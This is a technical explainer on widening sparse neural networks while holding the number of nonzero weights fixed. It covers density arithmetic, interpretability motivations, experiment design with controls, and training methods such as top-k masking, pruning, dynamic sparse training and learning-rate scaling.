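# Widening sparse neural networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed

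## What it means to widen a model without adding nonzero weights

Widening a neural network without adding nonzero weights means adding neurons to its layers while giving each neuron fewer connections, so that the total number of connections, or nonzero weights, stays the same. Some researchers have tried this in the hope that the wider model will perform its task better than a narrower one with the same number of nonzero weights. Others hope the model will be easier to interpret, since a neuron with sixteen connections ought to be easier to understand than one with several hundred.

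### Weights, width and masks

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which turns the list into a new one. The units that produce the numbers are called neurons or, in some kinds of layer, channels. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the loss, which is the network's error on its training examples, is low. A layer's width is its number of neurons or channels.

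A weight of exactly zero adds nothing to the sum, so it is equivalent to a missing connection. A network therefore has two sizes. Its total parameter count, P, is the number of weight positions, and its nonzero budget, K, is the number of weights that may be nonzero (also known as the L0 norm of the weights). The density is K/P and the sparsity is S = 1 − K/P, so a network with a density of 1/4 has a sparsity of 75%. The mask specifies which positions may hold a nonzero weight.

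The letter N means different things in different papers. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) use it for the number of nonzero weights. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the number of weights in a dense model, excluding its embeddings, the tables that translate words into numbers and back.

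### The operation

The smallest case is a single neuron with 256 incoming weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split such a neuron into two, divide the inputs equally between them, and keep the old weight values. The two neurons together still have 256 incoming weights. But each new neuron also gets a full copy of the old one's outgoing weights, so Kong and colleagues delete the smallest weights in the two matrices to remove the excess.

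Widening can start from an untrained network. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, multiply the widths of an untrained baseline by a widening factor f, then permanently set randomly chosen weights to zero so that the number of trainable weights matches the baseline. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, determine the mask during training by keeping the largest weights in each matrix after every step and setting the rest to zero.

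How quickly the connections thin out depends on the architecture. One example is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with eight layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it carries a list of d numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back in. The attention part of a layer, which moves information between tokens, has four d × d weight matrices, or 4d² weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights, which adds 8d². Kaplan and colleagues therefore count 12d² weights per layer, leaving out embeddings and minor items such as biases.

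With d = 128, eight layers hold 8 × 12 × 128² = 1,572,864 weights. Fix K at that number, so that the first model is fully dense, and double the width four times:

| Width d | Widening factor f | Total parameters P | Density K/P | MLP neurons per layer | Average connections per MLP neuron (in plus out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 1.57 million | 1 | 512 | 256 |
| 256 | 2 | 6.29 million | 1/4 | 1,024 | 128 |
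| 512 | 4 | 25.2 million | 1/16 | 2,048 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 101 million | 1/64 | 4,096 | 32 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 403 million | 1/256 | 8,192 | 16 |

Multiplying d by f multiplies both dimensions of every matrix by f, so P grows as f² and density falls as 1/f². Connections per neuron fall only as 1/f, because the same K nonzero weights are spread across f times as many neurons. On the last rung, an MLP neuron has 4,096 possible connections, of which 16 on average have nonzero weights. These averages assume that every matrix has the same density, a rule Gao and colleagues follow. Most of their models have the depth and width of this last rung, and in the sparsest about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

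In a network with one hidden layer, P rises only in proportion to f, because the task fixes the number of inputs and outputs and only the hidden layer can grow. Golubeva and colleagues worked with such a network on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels and ten possible labels, so each hidden neuron can have up to 794 weights. Five hidden neurons make 3,970 weights. Spread over 640 hidden neurons (f = 128), the same 3,970 weights fill 1/128 of the positions and leave each neuron about six connections. A transformer widened by the same factor would have a density of 1/16,384. Density is therefore a poor measure for comparing experiments across architectures, and the widening factor or the number of connections per neuron is a better one.

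The f² rule is exact for a transformer's layers but only approximate for the complete model, because the size of the embeddings is the vocabulary size times d, which also grows only in proportion to f. In a small model, the embeddings are a noticeable share of the total.

### What the wider model gains in principle

The wider model can represent every function that the narrower one can. If the narrow model's weights are copied into one corner of each larger matrix and everything else is set to zero, the output does not change. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) proves this for each part of a transformer. An added MLP neuron has no effect if its outgoing weights are zero. Added residual channels have no effect if they stay at zero and the normalization is adjusted for the new width. Transformers divide the residual stream by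 its root mean square, and padding 128 numbers with 1,920 zeros makes their root mean square four times smaller. Multiplying the normalization layer's scaling factors by √(old width / new width), here 1/4, restores the original values. The proof allows some of the new weights to be nonzero, but under a fixed budget they must all be zero because the copied weights already use all K nonzeros.

The wider model can also arrange its K weights in ways the narrow one can't, which is why Gao and colleagues call it "strictly more expressive". This is true if the model can use any mask, but not if it is restricted to one particular random mask, which will almost certainly exclude some of the weights needed to reproduce the narrow network.

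The number of possible masks is "P choose K", the number of ways to pick K positions out of P, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits it takes to specify one of them. When K is much smaller than P, this number is close to P^K / K!, and K! is roughly (K/e)^K. Hence

log₂(P choose K) ≈ K · log₂(eP/K).

At d = 128 there is only one possible mask, so specifying it takes no bits. At d = 256 an exact count gives about 3.2 bits per nonzero weight, or 5.1 million bits in all (the approximation, which is rough at a density of 1/4, gives 5.4 million). At d = 2,048 it is about 9.4 bits per nonzero weight, or 14.8 million bits. From there, each doubling of the width quadruples P and adds about two bits per nonzero weight, so the number of bits needed to specify a mask grows only logarithmically with the total number of parameters.

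*Interspace Pruning* (2022), a paper on sparse image networks, computes the ideal storage size of a network as the bits for its mask plus 32 bits for each remaining weight. By that measure, the mask of the widest model adds 9.4 bits to every 32, or about 29%, which is far less than 403 million free weights would hold.

These 14.8 million bits are an upper bound on what the mask can contribute. Reordering the MLP neurons within a layer changes the mask but not the function, though this redundancy accounts for only about 0.76 million bits. Whether training can choose the mask matters more. Frantar and colleagues note that a sparse model can store extra information in its pattern of zeros, which is plausible when training decides which weights survive. But a random mask fixed from the start, as in the experiments of Golubeva and colleagues, carries no information about the task, so if width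 helps there, the counting argument cannot be the reason.

### Circuits, superposition and interference

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does from its individual parts. They usually explain a behaviour by finding its circuit, the small set of nodes (neurons and channels) and edges (nonzero weights between them) that suffices for it. For example, one of the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code uses a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

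In dense networks such clean parts are rare. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is superposition. In superposition, the network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "past tense" or "inside a nested list") than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that sharing helps when the number of neurons is limited, since a network in superposition can probably match a much larger one that gives each feature its own neuron. The drawback is interference, the error that arises when features on the same neurons disturb one another.

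Widening a model without adding nonzero weights gives it more neurons but no more connections. The extra neurons remove part of the reason for features to share neurons. Kong and colleagues point to theoretical work in which features compete for connections as well as neurons, so a wide, sparse model should have less superposition, but still some.

Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the connections between those features overlap too. As a result, many links serve no purpose, even between correctly identified features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Written out as direct links between tokens, features and outputs, the model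 has about 331 million weights. The strongest direct link from the word fragment "IN" to any output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The link is a by-product of squeezing thousands of tokens and features through 256 residual channels. Most of the links matter very little, since deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

The last column of the ladder interests these researchers because a person explaining what a neuron does has to account for what goes into it and where its output goes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the company's bet on training networks with many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections instead of the thousands in a dense network. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many channels, and its connections are few enough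 to list. The two neurons and two attention channels at the center of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

Individual weights also seem easier to interpret in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated search for a simple explanation of each weight. The search found explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss in sparse models, compared with 0–3% of such weights in dense models.

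Widening the model leaves each neuron with fewer connections, but the total number to interpret stays the same. Every model in the series has 1.57 million nonzero weights, and the widest has sixteen times as many neurons to label as the narrowest. The hope is that any one behaviour will involve a smaller share of the model, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Other things called sparse

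Sparsity here is a property of the weights and is the same for every input. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from "ephemeral" sparsity, which changes from one example to the next. Two common designs have ephemeral sparsity, and widening them is a different experiment.

Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any given input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model with 8,192 MLP neurons per layer and kept only the eight most active for each token. Its neurons are much easier to interpret than those of a dense model with the same loss. But each neuron keeps all of its 512 connections, 256 in and 256 out, so adding a neuron adds 512 nonzero weights. Activation sparsity can be combined with weight sparsity, and Gao and colleagues also limit activations,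 to about one in four. An experimenter who changes both at once will not know which one caused the result.

A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because most experts are not used for any one token. But nearly all of the weights are nonzero, so adding experts raises K. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that such models would have less superposition, since neurons for German text need not run on French text. Korznikov and colleagues cite later work in which the active units still respond to many unrelated things.

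A short note titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* relates weight sparsity to circuit sparsity, the property interpretability researchers want, in which most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if the neurons and residual channels themselves are taken to be the features. The guarantee no longer holds if a neuron still mixes two concepts.

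### Three questions for an experiment

The first question is whether capability rises, meaning that a wider model with the same K reaches a lower loss or a higher accuracy on unseen data. The containment argument shows that a good wide model exists, but training is not guaranteed to find it and could well become harder with sixteen connections per neuron.

The second outcome is whether circuits become clearer, meaning that the model performs a given behaviour with fewer edges and that a person can follow those edges. A model could improve on one outcome but not the other, so an experiment has to measure both.

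The third is the extra computation that width requires. A computer that stores and multiplies zeros like any other number does 256 times as much work in the layers of the widest model on the ladder as in those of the narrowest, even though both models have the same number of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that weight-sparse training still takes substantially more compute than ordinary training, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

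## Choosing the budget, the widths and the comparison models

The experiment is meant to vary only the number of neurons that share K nonzero weights. Most of the design work goes into keeping the data, the computation and the true number of weights constant.

### What counts towards K

The ladder in the previous section included only the weights inside the layers. A language model also has embeddings, biases, normalization weights and sometimes a side table, and the experimenter has to decide which of these count toward the budget.

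Embeddings matter most because they grow with the width. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and separate tables for input and output, as in the models of Gao and colleagues, the embeddings have 2 × 2,048 × d entries at width d, which is 524,288 at d = 128 and 8,388,608 at d = 2,048. If the tables stay dense while the layers keep their 1,572,864 nonzero weights, the total number of nonzero weights rises from 2.1 million to almost 10 million. Any improvement might then come from the extra weights rather than the width.

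Gao and colleagues avoid this by making the embeddings and biases sparse too, which keeps K exactly constant. Because their normalization layers only rescale, they can multiply the scaling factors into the next matrix without adding a nonzero weight. Frantar and colleagues sparsify the embeddings of their language models just enough to match a smaller dense model. Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) study how to tune sparse models in *Sparse maximal update parameterization*. They leave embeddings, biases and normalization dense, and note that this keeps K only approximately constant.

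Some parameters, such as biases, can be left out of the budget with little effect. Kong and colleagues copy a neuron's bias to each of the neurons they split it into, so the number of biases grows with the width. But in a classifier with 512 inputs, eight hidden neurons and 100 classes, quadrupling the hidden neurons adds only 24 biases, compared with the network's 4,896 weights.

A side table can be larger than the whole budget. Gao and colleagues use a dense bigram table, which holds a score for every pair of tokens, and add the scores for the latest token directly to the model's output. The table improves the loss, and the sparse weights no longer have to encode which token tends to follow which. With 2,048 tokens, it has 2,048² = 4,194,304 entries, more than two and a half times the ladder's K. The table is the same size at every width, so its effect cannot be mistaken for an effect of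 width, but it can distort a comparison with a dense model that lacks one or with another paper's model of supposedly equal K. The safest rule is to give every model in the sweep the same table or none, and to report the table's size separately from K.

### Spreading K over the layers

The simplest rule is to give every matrix the same density. Frantar and colleagues use it for the linear layers of their transformers because it avoids layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in a layer and blocks the signal. The rule also adds nothing to tune.

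Equal density can still leave a small layer with too few weights. Golubeva and colleagues tested this on their handwritten-digit network by varying the density of the last layer separately. At a width of 160, the first layer has 125,440 positions for weights and the last has only 1,600. With 3,970 weights at equal density, the last layer would get 50 weights for 160 hidden neurons, so at least 110 neurons could not affect the output. In their best networks, the last layer kept more than 80% of its weights, and nearly all the removed weights came from the first layer.

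For larger networks they therefore adopted a rule that protects small layers. They describe it as removing weights in proportion to layer size, which would leave all layers equally dense. But their published code trims the largest layer until it is as small as the next largest, then trims those two equally, and so on until the total fits the budget. Suppose three layers have 8,000, 3,000 and 1,000 weights and the budget is 6,000. Equal density would leave 4,000, 1,500 and 500. Their code leaves 2,500, 2,500 and 1,000, so the smallest layer keeps all its weights.

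The choice also affects a transformer's circuits. Each MLP matrix has four times as many positions as an attention matrix, so levelling takes weights from the MLP first. Once all six matrices in a layer have the same number of nonzero weights, the MLP holds a third of the layer's weights, compared with two thirds at equal density, and its neurons have half as many connections.

A third option is to keep some layers at their original size. In deeper classifiers, Kong and colleagues widen only every other hidden layer, because widening two in a row would make the matrix between them too sparse. They also do not expand the final classification layer, which lets them handle tasks with 1,000 classes.

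A matrix with many nonzero weights overall may still contain neurons with almost none. Gao and colleagues prevent this by requiring at least four nonzero values per neuron or attention channel, though they report that this worsens the loss and are unsure whether they would use it again. The minimum also limits how far one can widen. Doubling the width once more, beyond the top of the ladder, would leave an MLP neuron with four incoming and four outgoing weights on average, so a minimum of four in each matrix would use up the entire MLP budget.

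In convolutional networks, the experimenter also chooses whether to remove single weights or whole kernels, the small grids of weights that link one channel to another. Golubeva and colleagues generally found little difference between the two, but in their smallest networks at low density, accuracy was up to 3 percentage points higher when they removed single weights.

### What each comparison model isolates

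A narrow **dense model with K weights** tests the main claim, that width helps at a fixed K. Frantar and colleagues consider this comparison essential for transformers, which shrink well. Older pruning studies of image networks often left it out because naively shrinking a network such as ResNet-50 tenfold gives a poor model.

**A dense model of the same width.** It has all P weights and shows how much a wider model gains when its weights grow too. Golubeva and colleagues use it to calculate the share of the improvement that width alone provides:

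share = (sparse wide − dense narrow) / (dense wide − dense narrow),

where each term is a test accuracy. A share near 1 means that the additional weights contributed little. The ratio becomes unstable when the two dense models score almost the same, so the raw accuracies should accompany it.

If a wide model with a learned mask beats one with a random mask at the same K and width, the choice of connections matters and not just their number. What this comparison measures depends on how the experimenter draws the random mask. Kong and colleagues compared their split neurons, which divide the original inputs without overlap, with copies that each draw the same number of inputs at random. The random version did worse, and they attribute this to overlap between the copies. But random drawing also leaves out some inputs, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. With two copies that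 each keep half of the inputs, about a quarter of the original neuron's inputs reach neither copy, and with four copies that each keep a quarter, about 32% reach none.

An experimenter needs several values of K at each width to tell whether widening improved the trade-off between capability and legibility or just moved the model to another point on it. Gao and colleagues found that changing K at a fixed width trades one for the other, whereas widening improves the trade-off. Using several values of K also makes it possible to find a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss, which they needed to compare circuit sizes fairly. The models they released follow this design. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* labels each model in the sweep by its expansion factor, K and activation sparsity, and lists dense models at one, two and four times a base width.

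A public dense model is a weaker control than a dense model trained to match the sparse one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* compares matched sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and adds Pythia-70m, a public dense language model. Pythia-70m helps show whether a finding extends to ordinary models, but it was trained on different data, so it cannot isolate the effect of sparsity.

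### Keeping everything else equal

Depth is the easiest property to hold fixed. Frantar and colleagues change only the hidden dimension of their transformers, which also lets them closely match the sizes of sparse and dense models. When Golubeva and colleagues widen an image network whose layers differ in width, they keep the ratios between the widths constant.

Training data and compute are harder to match. Frantar and colleagues argue that the sparse model should not get extra data or compute, because dense transformers also keep improving with more of either, and that the dense model should be well optimized. For example, if someone trains a model on 100 million images and then sparsifies it while training on another 100 million, the sparse model should be compared with a dense model trained on 200 million images. Likewise, if someone trains a model for 100,000 steps and then prunes half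 of its weights, the dense model with equal compute is half the size and trains for 200,000 steps, plus the number of steps that would use as much compute as the pruning did.

Kong and colleagues satisfy the first condition. They train a dense network for 25 epochs (passes through the data), split its neurons, and then train both the split and unsplit versions for 25 more epochs. The second condition conflicts with the first because a wide model usually needs more computation per token. Dey and colleagues report that an 87.5% sparse model used twice the training computation of its dense baseline at about the same K, with almost the same loss. A single comparison can match tokens or compute but not both, so an experiment needs a separate dense run for each.

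Weak baselines are easy to overlook. When Kong and colleagues trained a convolutional network together with a classifier of only four hidden neurons, the dense version averaged 1.0% accuracy on 100 classes over ten runs, which is chance level. The split version scored far higher, but a percentage improvement over a network that never learned the task is weak evidence of the value of width.

Poor tuning can also weaken a baseline. The best learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) changes with sparsity. Dey and colleagues warn that reusing dense settings for sparse models, which is standard practice, may lead to "inconclusive or even reversed findings". The error can favour either the sparse or the dense model. In their sweep at a fixed budget, the dense baseline improved significantly once they corrected its settings. Golubeva and colleagues tuned the learning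 rate on their smallest dense model and used it for every width. This favours the baseline, which makes the gains they found more credible, but it could also explain part of the decline at their largest widths. Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of learning rates for each model rather than using one rate for all. Gao and colleagues search for a new learning rate in every experiment.

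### Widening with bottlenecks instead of zeros

There are other ways to add neurons without adding weights, and Golubeva and colleagues tried two before they settled on sparsity.

A linear bottleneck replaces each weight matrix with the product of two matrices. A 128 × 128 matrix becomes the product of two 128 × 128 matrices, which have 32,768 weights in total. Widening the layer to 512 with the same number of weights requires shrinking the dimension between the two matrices to 32, since 512 × 32 + 32 × 512 is also 32,768. The product is then a 512 × 512 matrix with a rank of at most 32. Factorizing the matrices lowered accuracy even before the layers were widened, although the factorized network can represent the same functions as the original. Widening then raised accuracy up to a point, but typically not enough to make up the loss. Factorization changes the path that training takes, and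 the researchers could not separate that effect from the effect of width.

A nonlinear bottleneck alternates wide and narrow layers. For example, two consecutive 128 × 128 matrices have 32,768 weights in total, the same number as a 512 × 32 matrix followed by a 32 × 512 matrix, with a narrow layer of 32 neurons between them. This method keeps the number of layers fixed, but it improved the smallest network only mildly and did not improve the others.

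Bottlenecks are also poorly suited to interpretability. In the linear version, each neuron has only 32 incoming connections, but each carries a mixture of all 512 inputs. Sparsity leaves the layers as they are and connects each neuron directly to a few inputs.

### An example plan

The following sweep would suit a small group with a few GPUs. All models are transformers with eight layers, attention heads of 16 channels and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. They have no biases, positional embeddings or bigram table, and the normalization weights fold into the neighbouring matrices. Both embedding tables count towards the budget K, so a model of width d has P = 96d² + 4,096d weights. Each budget equals the number of weights in a dense model, so the sparse models can be compared with a dense one of exactly the same size.

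| Model | Width d | Nonzero weights | Density | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 64 and 128 | 655,360 and 2,097,152 | 100% | 1 billion |
| Learned mask, larger K | 256, 512, 1,024 | 2,097,152 | 28.6%, 7.7%, 2.0% | 1 billion |
| Learned mask, smaller K | 256, 512, 1,024 | 655,360 | 8.9%, 2.4%, 0.6% | 1 billion |
| Random fixed mask | 256, 512, 1,024 | 2,097,152 | 28.6%, 7.7%, 2.0% | 1 billion |
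| Dense, same width | 256, 512, 1,024 | 7.3, 27.3 and 104.9 million | 100% | 1 billion |
| Dense, narrow, equal compute | 128 | 2,097,152 | 100% | 13 billion |

Every sparse matrix has the same density. Even in the sparsest model, an MLP neuron has on average 6.4 incoming and 6.4 outgoing weights, which is above the minimum of four. In the last row, the narrow dense model uses roughly as much compute as the model with d = 512, counting multiplications by zero. Matching the compute of the model with d = 1,024 would take about 50 billion tokens.

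The table has 15 configurations. Each is trained at five learning rates with one random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data), which makes 75 tuning runs. Each configuration's best rate is then run with three new seeds, which adds 45 runs. One held-out set is used to choose the learning rate and another to measure the loss at the final step. Golubeva and colleagues instead report the best test accuracy a model achieved, which tends to overstate the performance of every model, especially erratic ones.

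Three seeds per model are common in this literature, but they are enough to detect only large differences. Golubeva and colleagues used three on their smaller image datasets and one on ImageNet, after checking in two cases that accuracy varied by less than 0.1% between seeds. Kong and colleagues used five to thirty. In this plan, if two models differ by less than the spread across their seeds, each gets five more seeds.

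## Training the wider, sparser model

Six of the 15 configurations in the example plan have a learned mask, so training has to find K good positions as well as the weights that go in them. If it finds poor ones, a wide model can lose to a narrow one even where width would have helped. Researchers use five main procedures:

| Procedure | Source of the mask | What it needs for all P positions |
|---|---|---|
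| Top-k after every step | The largest weights at each step | Weights, gradients and optimizer state throughout |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | The largest weights of a partly trained dense model | The same until pruning starts, then less and less in principle |
| Dynamic sparse training | Repeated dropping and regrowing | Nothing if regrowth is random; gradients at each mask update if it is gradient-based |
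| Fixed random mask | Chance | Nothing |
| Neuron splitting | A trained narrow model | Nothing beyond the narrow dense model |

### Keeping the largest weights after every step

Gao and colleagues begin with a dense model of the full width and thin it out as it trains. The number of weights they keep falls linearly from P to K over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. In pseudocode, leaving out their limit on activations:

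```
W = dense random weights
m, v = zeros at all P positions
for step t = 1 to T:
    L0 = P - (P - K) * min(1, t / (0.5 * T))   # 0.8 for the largest, sparsest models
    lr = base_lr * warmup_then_decay(t) / sqrt(L0)
    g = gradient of the loss at all P positions
    g = g / max(1, rms(g))                     # clip the root mean square to 1
    W, m, v = AdamW(W, g, m, v, lr)
    for each matrix M in W:
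        k = size(M) * L0 / P
        keep = the 4 largest entries of each neuron or attention channel
        add the largest remaining entries to keep until it holds k
        set all other entries of M to zero
```

AdamW, a standard optimizer, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient (how steeply the loss changes with that weight) and a running average v of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by the learning rate times m / (√v + ε) and also shrinks it slightly (weight decay). Gao and colleagues set the decay rates of the two averages to β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the weight decay to 0.1 and ε to 0.1.

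A weight at zero still has a gradient, so it receives a step like all the others. It stays nonzero only if that single step makes it larger than the smallest weight the model would otherwise keep. Otherwise it returns to zero and only its running averages carry over. Replacing an existing connection with a new one therefore becomes harder as the learning rate decays. The unusually large ε of 0.1 (a common default is 10⁻⁸) probably matters too. With a tiny ε, AdamW takes steps of similar size everywhere, however weak the gradient. With ε = 0.1, a weight whose gradients are far below 0.1 takes a step proportional to its gradient, which favours the positions where a new connection would reduce the loss most.

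Gao and colleagues believe their method could explore masks more efficiently. One alternative is to keep updating a hidden value for each masked weight, so that small steps can add up. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) adopts this design after ablations (comparisons that change one component at a time) on a language model with half a billion parameters, but its masks keep six of every eight weights. As another alternative, Gao and colleagues tried penalizing a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights on a toy language task, but the loss was slightly higher at every sparsity level. Under a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning.

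The top-k step can be approximate for most of training, as long as the last few steps are exact. One approximate version hurt results because it searched the matrix in blocks that lined up with the rows, which imposed an unintended structure on the mask.

### Gradual magnitude pruning

Frantar and colleagues train a dense model for the first 25% of the run, remove the smallest weights every 100 steps until the 75% mark, and train the surviving weights for the rest. At a fraction t of the way through the pruning period, the sparsity is

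S(t) = S · (1 − (1 − t)³).

The cubic schedule removes weights quickly at first, while there are plenty to spare, and slowly towards the end. Halfway through, the model has 87.5% of its final sparsity.

Gradual pruning cannot restore a weight once it has been removed, so the search depends on identifying the important weights early. Frantar and colleagues also tried three more elaborate methods, including RigL (described below) and AC/DC, which alternates between dense and sparse phases. These gave similar or worse results and were more sensitive to their settings. With 42 million nonzero weights at 87.5% sparsity, gradual pruning reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 5.81, compared with 6.11 for AC/DC. With 1.3 million, AC/DC was slightly better, at 14.59 compared with 14.73.

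Pruning can also start from a finished dense model. For image transformers at 50% and 75% sparsity, sparsifying from scratch took four to five times as much data as pruning an existing model to the same loss. If the data used to train the dense model is included, sparsifying from scratch takes at most a quarter as much as pruning. The example plan already includes dense models at every width, so pruning them would take little extra compute, but the pruned models would need dense controls trained on as much data.

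### Dropping and regrowing weights

Dynamic sparse training starts with K nonzero weights and never has more. At regular intervals it drops a fraction of the weights, choosing the smallest in magnitude, and activates the same number of empty positions, each starting at zero. The fraction usually shrinks over the run so that the set of active positions settles. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) picks the new positions at random, and RigL picks those with the largest gradients. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Data Is Scarce* that the two performed similarly on language models. They chose SET because RigL needed nearly twice the computing resources in their experiments.

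Random regrowth leaves many empty positions untried at low density. Suppose a run makes 1,000 mask updates that each replace 15% of the active weights on average. At a density of 1/4, SET tries each empty position about 50 times. At 1/256, the density of the widest model on the ladder, it tries each about 0.6 times on average, so more than half are never tried. RigL avoids this problem by comparing the gradients of all empty positions at every update.

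New weights can also destabilize training. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, trained a 240-million-parameter language model at a density of 1/4 and saw the loss jump after each mask update. A new weight has no gradient history, so m and v start at zero. Adam (AdamW without its form of weight decay) normally corrects for empty averages at the start of a run, but that correction has faded by the time the weight appears. Its first step is therefore

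learning rate × (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂),

or 3.16 times the learning rate with the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, however small the gradient. Established weights usually move by less than the learning rate. The diagnosis is convincing because Xiao and colleagues tested it from both sides. Updates that only removed weights caused no jumps, and saving the old optimizer state for regrown weights reduced or eliminated them. Their remedy is to restart the correction for each new weight and raise its learning rate gradually from zero. The choice of β₂ matters a great deal here. With the 0.95 that Gao and colleagues use, the same formula gives only 0.45 times the learning rate.

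Recent work on finding better masks has mostly tested moderate sparsity. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) reports lower perplexity than other dynamic methods on two sizes of GPT-2, and the advantage grows with sparsity, but its sparsest model has a density of 10%. Xiao and colleagues ran their main tests at 25% density. Neither result shows which method finds the best mask at densities below 1%, which the widest models in a sweep are likely to have.

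### Fixed masks and split neurons

A fixed random mask takes little compute because it requires no search. It can work at very low density. For example, Dey and colleagues trained language models with such masks at up to 99.2% sparsity.

Splitting takes its mask from a partly trained narrow network. The split changes the network's output, because applying the nonlinear function to two partial sums and adding the results is not the same as applying it to the whole sum. The network then has to recover during the remaining training, which may be why Kong and colleagues got the best final accuracy when they split early within a fixed total training time.

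The researchers normally keep the mask fixed after the split. In a further test, they periodically reactivated random weights and pruned an equal number of the smallest ones. With the best settings they tried, this improved on the fixed mask by 4.5% for networks that began with four neurons, 1.9% for eight and 0.5% for sixteen. So the mask produced by the initial split can be improved, at least in very small networks.

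### Why the learning rate has to change

Each training step changes a neuron's weighted sum by the total of its incoming weight changes, each multiplied by the corresponding input. Adam changes each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate and little on the size of the gradient. The sum therefore changes much less per step for a neuron with eight incoming weights than for one with 2,048, unless the learning rate is raised to compensate.

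Dey and colleagues derive from this that the learning rate should be inversely proportional to width times density, which is the average number of incoming weights per neuron. The variance of the initial weights should follow the same rule, so that signals neither fade nor grow across layers. In their experiments with standard settings, the best learning rate rose somewhat unpredictably with sparsity. With the correction, the best base rate stayed near 2⁻⁶ at every sparsity. The loss at 99.2% sparsity was 11.9% lower than with standard settings, and 1.9% lower than with a correction for width alone. But the derivation averages over many inputs per neuron, so it is less reliable when there are only eight.

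Wu and colleagues divide the dense learning rate by the density, 1 − S. They checked this on a model with 1.92 billion weight positions, trained with SET on 5.2 billion tokens. The best dense rate was 2⁻¹¹.

| Sparsity S | Learning rate | Multiple of the dense rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2^−8.75 | 4.8 | 17.24 |
| 0.75 | 2^−9 | 4 | **17.19** |
| 0.75 | 2^−9.25 | 3.4 | 17.39 |
| 0.875 | 2^−7.75 | 9.5 | 18.31 |
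| 0.875 | 2^−8 | 8 | **18.26** |
| 0.875 | 2^−8.25 | 6.7 | 18.32 |

The best rates are exactly four and eight times the dense one, as the rule predicts. But the sweep extends only about 19% to either side of the prediction, and at S = 0.875 the three results are almost the same. The sweep is good evidence that sparse models need a much higher rate, but weaker evidence for the exact rule.

Gao and colleagues use a factor of 1/√L0, where L0 is the current number of nonzero weights. For the widest model on the ladder, the factor rises 16-fold as the count falls from P to K. They found this rise necessary to get any benefit from annealing. Because L0 is a count and not a density, all models with the same K end up with the same factor, whatever their width. Xiao and colleagues divide the dense rate by the square root of the density. The four rules give quite different advice:

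| Rule | Density falls to a quarter, same width | Width doubles, same K |
|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | × 4 | × 2 |
| Wu and colleagues | × 4 | × 2.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | × 2 | × 2, before any change in the dense rate |
| Gao and colleagues | × 2 | × 1 |

The figure of 2.8 combines a fourfold increase for density with a decrease for size, because Wu and colleagues lower the dense rate as the total parameter count grows.

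The disagreement may come from how the changes in a neuron's incoming weights add up. If they all push the neuron's output in the same direction, their combined effect is proportional to their number, which leads to the rules with a factor of 4; if they are mostly independent, it is proportional to the square root of their number, which leads to a factor of 2. The large ε that Gao and colleagues use also makes the size of each step depend on the gradient, which the derivation by Dey and colleagues does not cover. Gao and colleagues also search for a base rate in every experiment, so their factor only needs to produce the right shape for the schedule.

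None of the rules is reliable enough to replace a sweep of learning rates. For the example plan's move from the dense model with d = 128 to the sparse one with d = 1,024 and the same K, the rules suggest multiplying the learning rate by 1 (Gao), about 6 (Dey) or about 19 (Wu). Five rates spaced a factor of two apart, from the narrow model's best rate to 16 times that, cover most of this range. If the best result is at either end, the sweep needs to extend past that end.

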